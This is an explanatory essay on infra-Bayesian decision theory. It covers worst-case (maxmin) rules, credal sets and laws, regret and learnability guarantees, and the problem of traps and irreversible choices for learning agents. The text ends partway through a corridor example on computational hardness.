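# Pessimism where learning is impossible: traps, irreversible steps and one-shot choices in infra-Bayesian decision theory

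## Why are worst-case decision rules called too pessimistic, and how does infra-Bayesianism answer?

In decision theory, the standard Bayesian way to choose under uncertainty is to give a probability to every possible state of the world and take the option with the highest expected reward. Worst-case rules are the main rival when an agent has no good grounds for such probabilities, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is built on a worst-case rule, so it is open to the old complaint that agents who follow such rules are too cautious to get much done.

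### The maxmin rule and the complaint against it

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the simplest version in 1950. For each option, find the worst state of the world that you consider possible, then take the option whose worst state is least bad. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sets out this criterion and notes a hybrid that mixes it with averaging. The hybrid is the one that matters here. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it its foundations in 1989, and in it the agent looks for the worst probability distribution instead of the worst state:

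$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\,r(a)\,]$$

Here r(a) is the reward from option a, and C is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that replaces a Bayesian's single distribution. "Convex" means that C contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary. Neither condition restricts the agent much, since adding the missing mixtures and boundary points to a set does not change any option's worst expected reward, as Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. This is the maxmin rule, which chooses the option whose worst expected reward over all the distributions in C is highest.

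The worst-case rule has justifications other than pessimism. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by the formula above. One of these conditions is uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. The rule also fits how people bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays 1 if the named colour is drawn. People usually value red and black equally within each urn but value both bets on the second urn less. No single probability of red for the second urn produces this pattern, because the values of its two bets would have to add up to 1. A credal set in which the chance of red runs from 0.3 to 0.7 does produce it, because each bet on the second urn then has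 a worst case of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the first.

Worst-case rules are called too pessimistic because an option's possible gains don't affect the choice. Suppose a safe option yields 0.4, while a risky one yields an average somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and the agent has no probabilities within that range. The agent takes the safe option because the risky one's worst case is 0.3, and it would do the same if the upper end were 0.5 or 1. It avoids a possible loss of 0.1 but may give up a gain of up to 0.5.

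Leonard Savage called Wald's worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" in a 1951 review of Wald's book. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that he objected to looking only at worst-case states and proposed a rule based on regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best option in the true state. His more serious objection, beyond missed gains, was that someone who follows Wald's rule may ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

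That charge is justified. Suppose the agent faces the same two options for 1,000 rounds and judges each complete plan by its worst case. If the risky option really yields 0.3, every round spent trying it loses 0.1, so the plan with the best worst case never tries it. Already having data does not help either. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, analysed a policy maker who has noisy data about a new policy's benefits and must either adopt it or keep the status quo. They proved that, in a general class of such problems, the maxmin rule preserves the status quo regardless of the data. Suppose the status quo always yields the same. Noise can produce encouraging data even where the policy does harm, so any plan that ever adopts the policy does worse than the status quo in some possible state.

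### Why anyone would build a learning theory on such a rule

Kosoy and Appel came to the worst case from a different problem, which is that a Bayesian learner's hypotheses may not include the true environment. Such a learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of how its environment behaves, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If the true environment is among them, an assumption called realizability, theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions approach the truth. Otherwise there is no general guarantee. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on the theory, gives an example. A learner assumes that it is watching a coin of fixed but unknown bias, and estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long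 run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't occur at all in the next run, and this doesn't improve with more flips.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that adding more hypotheses can never be enough for an agent inside the world. The agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. A world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent, so no hypothesis the agent can use describes that world exactly. Self-reference also creates a paradox, since an agent that hears a prediction of its own action can do the opposite.

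Other agents cause the same problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. So if Alice's strategy belongs to the class, Bob may learn to do well against the whole class by playing a strategy that Alice has ruled out.

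One reader of the introductory essay objected that an agent can learn a rule without being able to run it. Suppose one rule gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and another gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, yet you can find out which rule is in force with a single query about a fully connected network. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that can be written down and feasibly learned and that also includes an exact description of the universe. That is a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof, but it is a very safe one for an agent in the open world.

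### Laws, Murphy and the prior

If the agent can't describe its environment completely, it can use an incomplete description. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, constrains what the environment may do and leaves the rest open. For example, if the world is an endless sequence of bits, one law might be that every even-numbered bit is zero. This law doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for any computer. Mathematically, the law is the credal set of all distributions over sequences that make the even-numbered bits zero.

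Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why the agent shouldn't put ordinary probabilities on the members of the set and average them. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it also makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and these are simple enough for the agent to compute. The agent would again be certain of something false, that the whole world is simple.

For an agent that acts, a law assigns a credal set to each policy, a policy being a complete plan of what to do after every possible history. The set contains the courses of events that the law allows if the agent follows that plan. Expositions of the theory bring in an imagined opponent, Murphy, who knows the plan and picks whichever allowed behaviour is worst for the agent. Nobody needs to believe in Murphy. In Kosoy's account of credal sets the opponent is only a mathematical way of expressing aversion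 to the uncertainty that has no probabilities. (The full theory works with somewhat more general objects than credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes them as probabilities with an added offset, and Kosoy says that she and Appel needed them to make an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. Credal sets are enough for everything that follows.)

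The agent holds many laws at once and gives each a weight. These weights form its prior over laws, and the value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \ \min_{P \in \Lambda_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{total reward}]$$

where Λᵢ is the i-th law and wᵢ its weight. The minimum stands inside the sum. Murphy does his worst within each law separately, but he does not get to choose the law.

### What the prior changes

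Suppose the safe option again pays 0.4, but three laws replace the single range for the risky option. Each law has the form "the risky option pays at least c on average", with c = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent gives most weight to the worst law, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. If it can choose only once, it values the risky option at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.36 and takes the safe one.

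An agent that has 1,000 rounds and sees its payoffs can try the risky option with a stop-loss. It tracks how far it has fallen behind what the safe option would have yielded, and returns to the safe option for good once it is 5 behind. A single round can add at most 0.4 to the shortfall, so the total can never exceed 5.4. If c = 0.7 holds, the chance of ever hitting the limit is below one in 100,000, whatever Murphy does within that law.

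| Plan | Worst case if c = 0.3 (weight 0.8) | Worst case if c = 0.5 (weight 0.1) | Worst case if c = 0.7 (weight 0.1) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Always risky | 300 | 500 | 700 | 360 |
| Risky with stop-loss | at least 394 | at least 498 | just under 700 | about 435 |

So even this pessimistic agent tries the risky option, and as the payoffs confirm c = 0.7, it keeps choosing that option permanently. A plain maxmin agent with the single range 0.3 to 0.9 would have chosen the safe option in all 1,000 rounds.

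Good payoffs never refute the law with c = 0.3, because "at least 0.3" allows Murphy to give a payoff of 0.7 for a while and 0.3 afterwards. The agent doesn't have to rule out this drop if its plan does nearly as well as possible under every law on its list. The stop-loss is such a plan, because the agent can still go back to the safe option. Kosoy and Pathak prove a general result of this kind for laws built from linear constraints. Their learner's total shortfall, measured against the worst-case value of the true law, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

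Kosoy replies to the charge of pessimism that infra-Bayesianism "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but ...". A reader had objected that in the worst case one has a stroke in the next few seconds, and that nobody sensible plans around that. Kosoy answered that one of the agent's laws can put an upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and that the agent will learn this law and plan accordingly.

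The agent's pessimism then depends on whether its uncertainty is between laws or inside one. Uncertainty between laws goes into the prior, where the agent averages over it and can reduce it with experience. For uncertainty inside a law, the agent assumes that Murphy picks the worst case. Kosoy's thesis on bandits (repeated choices among fixed options) illustrates both kinds with a system that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one district make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, and the system can learn that number from traffic counts. How the trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. The system doesn't try to predict this split, and instead chooses timings that still work under the worst one.

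The introductory essay uses a betting game to explain why the inner part is resolved by the worst case rather than by an average, which would be less pessimistic. Omega, who is good at predicting its opponent, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a right answer pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and declining to answer pays about 0.48. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to whether he is right, so he expects 0.5 and plays. Omega asks him a question he would get wrong if there is one, so he wins only if he is right on both, and he averages 0.25. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose, sees that the worst would give her less than 0.48, and declines. The example is a fair criticism of Bob's approach, but because it contains a real adversary, it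 doesn't show how much Ingrid's caution would reduce her payoff in a world where the part she cannot model is complicated but not adversarial.

The reply also has drawbacks. Kosoy and Pathak still assume that the learner's class contains a true law. This assumption is far weaker than realizability, since a law may leave nearly everything open, but the guarantee is only as good as the strongest true law in the class. Whoever writes the laws also decides how cautious the agent will be. Given the same ignorance about the risky option, "somewhere from 0.3 to 0.9", the agent was timid when one law covered the whole range and enterprising when the range was divided among three laws.

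The set-up also helped the stop-loss plan. Losses were small, the safe option stayed open, the agent observed every payoff, and it had 1,000 rounds in which to recover what it lost by trying the risky option. An agent whose first bad trial closes off the safe option cannot return to it. An agent with a single round can only compare 0.36 with 0.4, and one that never observes the risky option's payoffs cannot keep a tally of them. In each of these cases, the agent may never be able to learn some of what it doesn't know. Its caution about that part is residual pessimism, which no experience available to it would remove. What should an agent do about that part if the theory only tells it to assume the worst?

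## What does a regret guarantee promise, and what pessimism does it leave in place?

The claim that an infra-Bayesian agent learns whatever can be learned rests on theorems about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same law. These theorems hold only under certain conditions, and even then they guarantee less than one might expect.

### Regret and learnability

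Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the agent's discounted average reward

$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

The regret of a policy π under a law Λ is then

$$\text{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'}\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi')}\mathbb{E}_P[U_\gamma]\;-\;\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U_\gamma]$$

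The first term is the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve under the law, or the law's floor for short. The second term is the worst-case value of the agent's policy. Murphy chooses the worst case in both terms and may choose differently for the two policies.

A discount factor γ of 0.999 gives the agent an effective lifetime of about 1,000 rounds, and an early mistake that loses 5 units of reward in total lowers its average reward by about 0.005. At 0.99999, the same mistake lowers the average by 0.00005. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret that tends to zero under every law in the class as γ tends to 1. The policy may depend on the agent's lifetime but not on the true law, which the agent doesn't know.

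An agent that maximises value averaged over its prior learns any countable learnable class, as long as the prior gives every law nonzero weight. David Matolcsi explains why in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. If some family of policies learns the class, that family's regret, averaged over the prior, tends to zero. The agent has the lowest possible average regret, so its average regret tends to zero too. Its regret on a law with a weight of 0.01 can be at most 100 times the average, so it eventually learns that law as well, though perhaps much later than the others.

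### Why Murphy can't push a bandit learner below the floor

In the simplest case, a law assigns each action a fixed credal set of distributions over outcomes, and the agent's past actions don't affect what is available now. The best policy against Murphy always plays the action a\* with the highest worst-case expected reward, v.

Matolcsi's proof uses a simple learner that plays the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. Murphy knows this policy and may give high rewards for a while to mislead the agent. But whenever the agent plays a\*, Murphy must pick a distribution with an expected reward of at least v. Although he can switch distributions between rounds, chance fluctuations even out, so after many trials a\*'s average is very unlikely to be noticeably below v. The agent prefers another action b only while b's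 average is at least as high as a\*'s, and it returns to a\* if Murphy pushes b's average lower.

For example, suppose a\* always yields a reward of 0.5. Murphy lures the agent to b by giving 0.7 per round for 100 rounds, then gives 0.3 from then on. After another 100 rounds, b's average has fallen to 0.5 and the agent leaves b. Over those 200 rounds, b has yielded 70 + 30 = 100, the same as a\* would have. Murphy can only cancel the extra reward he gave earlier. The agent still loses some reward to exploration and early bad luck, but this loss per round tends to zero as the agent's lifetime grows.

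This learner never looks at a list of laws. It simply compares averages, and it has vanishing regret under every bandit law at once.

When actions also change the state of the world, the agent has to compare longer plans. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy proved learnability for laws with finitely many states if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law. Kosoy has mentioned weaker conditions that also suffice, such as that the agent can always force a return to the starting state.

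### How fast the agent learns

A limit as γ tends to 1 doesn't determine how long learning takes. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study problems with a fixed number of rounds T and ask how fast total regret grows with T. They call a problem learnable if total regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, which means that regret per round shrinks at least as fast as T^(p−1).

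Their answer depends on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapt from earlier work on ordinary probabilistic models. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent can miss while learning almost nothing from its actions about which law holds. The parameter ε sets how closely a law must match the agent's current beliefs to count as hard to distinguish from them. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate the laws well enough, the problem is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn at the required rate.

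The estimation step is harder than it is for a Bayesian. Suppose a true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, and the actual reward is 0.8. A learner could keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting the law, but it would overestimate its reward each time. Appel and Kosoy address this with an imaginary prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits when the market's odds conflict with that law, and an extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. Since the total wealth is fixed, no bettor can keep winning, so neither kind of error can persist.

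An "action" in this framework can be a whole policy for an episode of several steps, so the results also cover tasks with states, provided every episode starts afresh. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, but they leave open whether an efficient one can match its regret bound.

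### What the guarantee needs

The bandit learner could recover from taking Murphy's bait because a\* was still available afterwards and gave the same reward as before. Every version of the guarantee assumes in some form that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The results for laws with states require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and in Appel and Kosoy's setting each episode starts afresh. If a class contains a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the loss, the argument can fail as soon as the agent takes its first exploratory step.

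The agent also needs time. For a small task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, Appel and Kosoy's bound falls to 0.1 per episode only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper limit on regret, so a learner may need far fewer episodes, but some classes are slow to learn. Kosoy has compared two toy models that differ in whether the laws are equations or inequalities. If the laws are linear equations, the agent makes at most as many mistakes as the hypotheses have dimensions. In the other model, each law guarantees a minimum reward for each action, which depends on how well the action matches a hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. Murphy can give slightly less than the maximum reward for nearly every action, so each attempt rules out only a small patch of directions, and the number of attempts needed to get close to the floor grows exponentially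 with the dimension.

Finally, the agent has to see its rewards. The bandit learner keeps an average reward for each action, and the agents in Appel and Kosoy's framework calculate each reward from the action and the observation that follows. If the reward depends on something the agent never observes, the agent has no averages to compare.

### A floor under the agent's reward

When all these conditions hold, the agent's average reward approaches at least the floor of the true law, which may be far below what it could have earned in the actual world. Kosoy describes this "weaker notion of regret" as a trade-off for assuming so little about the environment. The usual theory of adversarial bandits compares a learner with the best single arm for the actual payoffs. Learners in that setting can meet this higher standard when there are few arms, or when rewards depend on the arm in a regular way,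 but it isn't always attainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems with states in which, whatever the learner does, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

The weaker standard is less restrictive than it sounds, because several laws can be true of the same world. If an arm always pays 0.65, then "this arm pays at least 0.3" and "this arm pays at least 0.6" are both true. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every law in its class will earn at least about as much as the highest floor set by any true law in that class. The size of the guarantee therefore depends on which true laws the class contains.

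An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* shows how much this matters. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 1 gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. The agent's only law consists of the two ranges. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so the agent always pulls it, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

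It keeps to arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps paying more. If arm 1 always pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per round for its whole life. The paper defends this as correct under Knightian uncertainty, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent chooses it. (In a different experiment in the same paper, a bandit with a possible catastrophe, the agent does learn.)

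That defence is overstated. The simple learner that follows the best average is also guaranteed nearly 0.4 per round in the long run, whatever the adversary does within the two ranges, but it would move to arm 1 if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards. To lure it there, an adversary would have to give it those higher rewards, as Murphy did above. The agent in the experiment never moves because it exactly maximises the worst case of a single law, like the plain maxmin agent in the previous section.

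Suppose we add a second law, "arm 1 yields at least 0.6", with weight w. An agent with a single round values arm 1 at 0.3(1 − w) + 0.6w, so it chooses arm 1 only if w is above one third. An agent with 1,000 rounds can use the stop-loss plan from the previous section, with arm 2 as the safe option. The plan again loses at most 5.4 in total if only the original ranges hold, and it gains almost 200 if the new law holds. A weight of 3% is therefore enough to make trying arm 1 worthwhile, and the weight needed falls further as the agent's lifetime grows.

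The table compares the long-run average that low regret guarantees in three worlds, all of which respect the two ranges.

| What the arms really do | Guarantee with the ranges alone | Guarantee with the added law | Best single arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 always pays 0.65, arm 2 always 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Arm 1 always pays 0.65, arm 2 always 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Arm 1 pays 0.7 for its first 100 pulls and 0.3 afterwards, arm 2 always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

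In the first world, the added law raises the guarantee by 0.2, so most of the pessimism came from the choice of hypotheses. A finer list of laws would close the remaining gap of 0.05. The second world needs a further law about arm 2, such as "arm 2 pays at least 0.75". In the third world, the added law is false, and no true law about what either arm always pays could guarantee more than 0.4, so the pessimism there comes from the world. The agent doesn't know in advance which of these worlds it is in, but here it can find out without losing too much.

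### Can a low-regret agent do something it knows to be bad?

A guarantee about total reward doesn't determine what the agent does in any particular round. Matolcsi gives an example in which each round shows a 0 or a 1, and the agent's actions have no influence on which. When the payoffs are converted to rewards between 0 and 1, seeing a 1 lowers the reward by 0.91, and playing action Y instead of X lowers it by a further 0.09, so X is always better. Consider the policy "play Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and play X for good after the first break". Under most bandit laws the pattern soon breaks by chance. Under the others Murphy can show a 1 in nearly every round, which reduces the agent's total reward more than keeping the bits alternating so that it goes on playing Y. This foolish policy therefore has vanishing regret under every bandit law, even though it plays the worse action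 forever if the bits really do alternate.

A better list of laws can rule this out, even if the laws don't describe the world completely. Suppose bit number n is 1 exactly when no square above 1 divides n, which makes about 61% of the bits 1s. The law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0" doesn't determine the other bits, but it means Murphy could show 1s in at most two thirds of the rounds. He therefore gives up only about 0.05 per round by producing the actual sequence, and he would gain 0.09 if that sequence led the agent to play Y. A policy with low regret under this law can't be led to play Y in this way.

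The agent is therefore protected if its laws explain enough of its good fortune. Matolcsi gives an example of what can happen otherwise. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It stubs its toe in the rain, which is about what it expects in a world run by Murphy. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. None of its laws explains why Murphy would allow this, so the agent has no good plan for this case and may as well touch the stove.

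Kosoy replied that this misreads the agent's behaviour. The agent touches the stove to test hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without such exploration. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish, and their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent was past exploring, since the stove had already burned it many times. He found it odd that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would not touch the stove.

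Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but expected natural algorithms to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis gave them a reason to. Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would forbid it, such as converging to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. The difficulty was that two laws can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never finishes learning that the stove is bad, because touching it might always have some undiscovered benefit.

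Exploration justifies touching the stove occasionally, but the guarantee allows much more. If the law's floor is 0.5 per round and leaving the stove alone would earn the agent 0.7, the agent can touch it every round, lose 0.2 each time, and still reach the floor. Matolcsi considered adding laws under which the average loss from everything except the stove is at most c, for many values of c, so that some law would account for the good luck. But it is hard to choose the period for this average. If the laws fix a period, such as 100 rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck violates them all. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the class may stop being learnable. For example, a law might have a stove burn the agent for half its life and then turn things to gold. However long the agent lives, it can only test this law by spending half its life touching the stove.

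### Would another rule learn as well?

If the benchmark is so low because it assumes the worst, one could try to replace the maxmin rule itself. Kosoy has proposed learnability as the test for a replacement: a rule passes if an agent that follows it can still learn natural classes of laws, with regret now measured by the new rule. According to Kosoy, who states these results without proof, one family that passes scores an option by

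$$t \times (\text{best expected reward}) + (1-t) \times (\text{worst expected reward})$$

where t is a fixed number from 0 to 1. Rules that never lower an option's score when the law allows more behaviours also seem to pass. They amount to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent, and Kosoy finds them uninteresting. Other combinations fail in general, for example adding up the worst cases of two different reward functions. Whether any further rules pass is an open problem. If none do, Kosoy argues, this would be a new kind of justification for maxmin, since as far as Kosoy knows no axiomatic account of decision-making has used learnability as a criterion.

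The test doesn't currently single out full pessimism. In the previous section's one-off choice, the agent could take a sure 0.4 or a risky option that yields between 0.3 and 0.9 on average. The mixed rule scores the risky option at 0.3 + 0.6t, so an agent using it takes the risk once t exceeds one sixth. An agent can therefore be much less cautious about what it can't learn and still learn the rest. The test also can't help where a mistake is permanent. If one first move leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting loss, and the agent can't tell which is which, the class isn't learnable for any t.

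## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it can recover from its errors, as the bandit learners of the previous section always could. In the simplest case where it can't, the agent must open one of two doors in its first round. In world 1, door A gives a reward of 1 forever and door B gives 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. Nothing the agent does afterwards changes its reward.

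A policy that opens door A with probability p earns p on average in world 1, where the best policy earns 1, so its regret there is 1 − p. In world 2 its regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. This holds for any discount factor, so no family of policies can bring both regrets to zero, even as the agent's time horizon grows.

Matolcsi uses this example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* and points out that it applies equally to infra-Bayesian agents. Every ordinary environment is also a law in which Murphy has no choices, so regret under that law equals ordinary regret. Adding laws to the agent's list raised the guarantee in the bandit example, but it can't help here, because a class that contains both worlds stays unlearnable whatever else it contains.

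After one round, the agent knows for certain which world it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

### When a trap prevents learning

A trap is only a problem for learning if the agent's hypotheses disagree about where it is and the agent can't find out safely. If every hypothesis puts a cliff in the same place, the agent just stays away from the cliff. If the agent could spend its first ten rounds reading a sign that says which door is which, it would read the sign, and the ten lost rounds would matter less and less as its lifetime grew. Kosoy has argued that people often deal with traps like this. Nobody has to start a nuclear war to test whether it is a bad idea, because people already know enough from safer experience. (One of Kosoy's proposals, the "expanding safety envelope", would have an agent explore only actions it knows to be safe until these reveal further safe ones.)

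Mistakes can also be nearly permanent. Suppose that the wrong door lets the agent out after D rounds, and it can then open the other one. An agent that chooses wrongly loses a fraction 1 − γ^D of its average reward. With γ = 0.999 and D = 100, the loss is about 0.1. With D = 10,000 it is almost total, but an agent with γ = 0.99999 would again lose only about 0.1. The class is therefore learnable for any fixed D, although an agent with a short life may never benefit. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy makes the general point that regret bounds have to get worse as the time needed to move between states grows, because a trap can develop in the limit.

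### One door and a safe alternative

The two-door agent had to gamble. Now suppose the agent has one chance to open a single door, and can decline. If it declines, it earns a safe reward of s in every round. If it opens the door, it earns either 1 or 0 in every round from then on.

The agent's choice depends on how its hypotheses divide up the two cases. If "the door is good" and "the door is bad" are separate laws, with a prior weight of q on the good one, then opening is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, and the agent opens the door when q is greater than s. If a single law allows both cases, Murphy picks the bad one, so opening is worth 0 and the agent declines for any positive s. The table shows the results for s = 0.4.

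| The agent's hypotheses | Choice | Reward if the door is good | Reward if the door is bad | Largest regret under its own laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laws, q = 0.8 | Opens | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two laws, q = 0.3 | Declines | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One law that allows both cases | Declines | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

None of these agents can learn from experience before it chooses. The agent with a weight of 0.8 may be badly wrong about the door. The agent with a weight of 0.3 may be passing up more than twice its present reward, but it learns nothing by declining. With two separate laws, no policy does well under both. An agent that chooses at random does best by opening the door with probability 0.6, and it still has a regret of 0.24 under each law.

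The agent with a single law behaves exactly like the agent in the row above it, but it has no regret because the floor of its law is 0.4 and it earns 0.4. Putting both cases into one law secures the guarantee by lowering the benchmark, but it also makes the agent permanently cautious.

In the previous section's two-armed bandit, a longer life lowered the weight that the hopeful law needed for the agent to experiment, because the agent could stop after a small loss. With the door, the possible gain and the possible loss both grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime. An agent that lives for 1,000 rounds stands to gain 600 or lose 400, and one that lives for a million stands to gain 600,000 or lose 400,000, so the weight needed is 40% in both cases.

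### Was the reply meant to cover this case?

Kosoy doesn't claim to have solved the problem of traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists it separately from the problem of agents whose hypotheses leave out the true environment, and presents infra-Bayesianism as an approach to the second problem. Kosoy describes traps as a fault in how conventional regret guarantees are defined, rather than in the agent. In a discussion of an agent that Cohen and Hutter designed to avoid traps through pessimism, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism is, to a first approximation, "orthogonal to dealing with traps". Matolcsi likewise calls traps an independent concern that the theory doesn't try to address. The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers traps in its summary of ordinary reinforcement learning, before introducing the infra-Bayesian versions of the same concepts.

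The reply to the charge of pessimism, that the agents learn what can be learned, is still true here, because no agent can learn the right door in time. A Bayesian with a single prior is in the same position as the agent with two separate laws, so the difficulty isn't specific to infra-Bayesianism.

But the reply also can't be used to defend an agent's caution about irreversible steps. Kosoy says that the theory assumes the worst only about what is unknowable, but "unknowable" is an odd word for what lies behind a door when the agent could find out by taking the risk of opening it. Whether it should take that risk depends on q, or on whether the designer wrote one law or two, and the learning theorems don't cover either.

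Matolcsi calls the lack of a good model of how to act around traps a serious limit on the mathematics of real agents, because the real world is full of traps, most notably death. Traps also occur where infra-Bayesianism should be most useful, in dealing with other agents. One reason for using laws is that an agent can't fully describe other agents, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that traps are especially troublesome there because those agents have memories. An agent that betrays a partner once to see what happens can't return to the state before the betrayal.

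### What "optimal" means without a guarantee

Kosoy has noted that an optimal infra-Bayesian policy still exists when the prior can't be learned. It is the policy with the highest prior-weighted value V(π). This definition doesn't require learning, and the one-door agents above were all optimal in this sense.

Calling a choice "optimal" means much less here, though, because it depends on the prior. For a learnable class, any two priors that give every law some weight lead to nearly the same performance in the long run. With the two doors, opening A is optimal if the prior gives world 1 more than half the weight, and opening B is optimal if it gives world 1 less. The agent gets no evidence about which world it is in until after it has chosen.

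Kosoy raises the same worry about ordinary Bayesian agents. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one, and without a further guarantee it isn't clear why the agent should do especially well in ours. In the same essay, Kosoy considers an AI system whose prior differs somewhat from its user's. Although this difference wouldn't matter in a learnable setting, reality contains traps, so it does matter, "but perhaps not critically".

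We could restore the guarantee by redefining the hypotheses, but this wouldn't improve the agent's prospects. Suppose that worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely, and that we replace them with the single hypothesis "a fair coin decided which door is good". This hypothesis averages the two worlds with fixed weights, unlike a law that allows both and leaves the choice to Murphy. Every policy now has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy has zero regret. As Kosoy discusses, a policy's expected reward depends only on the overall mixture of environments, whereas its regret also depends on how we divide that mixture into hypotheses. Kosoy hopes to use this to separate what an agent could reasonably learn from what is just chance.

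### Why the optimal policy is hard to compute

Even if we accept the prior and give up on guarantees, the agent still has to find its optimal policy. Without traps, an agent with an explicit list of small environments can come close to Bayes-optimal performance in the long run with a reasonable amount of computation. Kosoy's note *Computational complexity of RL with traps* gives the example of posterior sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, updates on what it sees, and picks again.

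When there are traps, approximating the optimal policy is NP-hard, even if every hypothesis is deterministic and has few states. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. According to Kosoy's note, an efficient algorithm can't in general get within less than about one divided by the number of hypotheses of the optimum.

A corridor with many junctions, where an agent turns left or right at each one, illustrates the difficulty. Each hypothesis specifies three turns, such as left at junction 2, right at junction 5 and left at junction 9. Any one of them immediately takes the agent to a room where its reward is 1 for ever. If it reaches the end of the corridor without making any of them, its reward is 0 for ever. Suppose there are 200 such hypotheses with equal weights. Until the agent reaches the good room, it sees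 only the next junction, so its plan is a fixed sequence of turns. For a long-lived agent, the plan's value is the share of the 200 hypotheses for which it includes at least one of the three turns.

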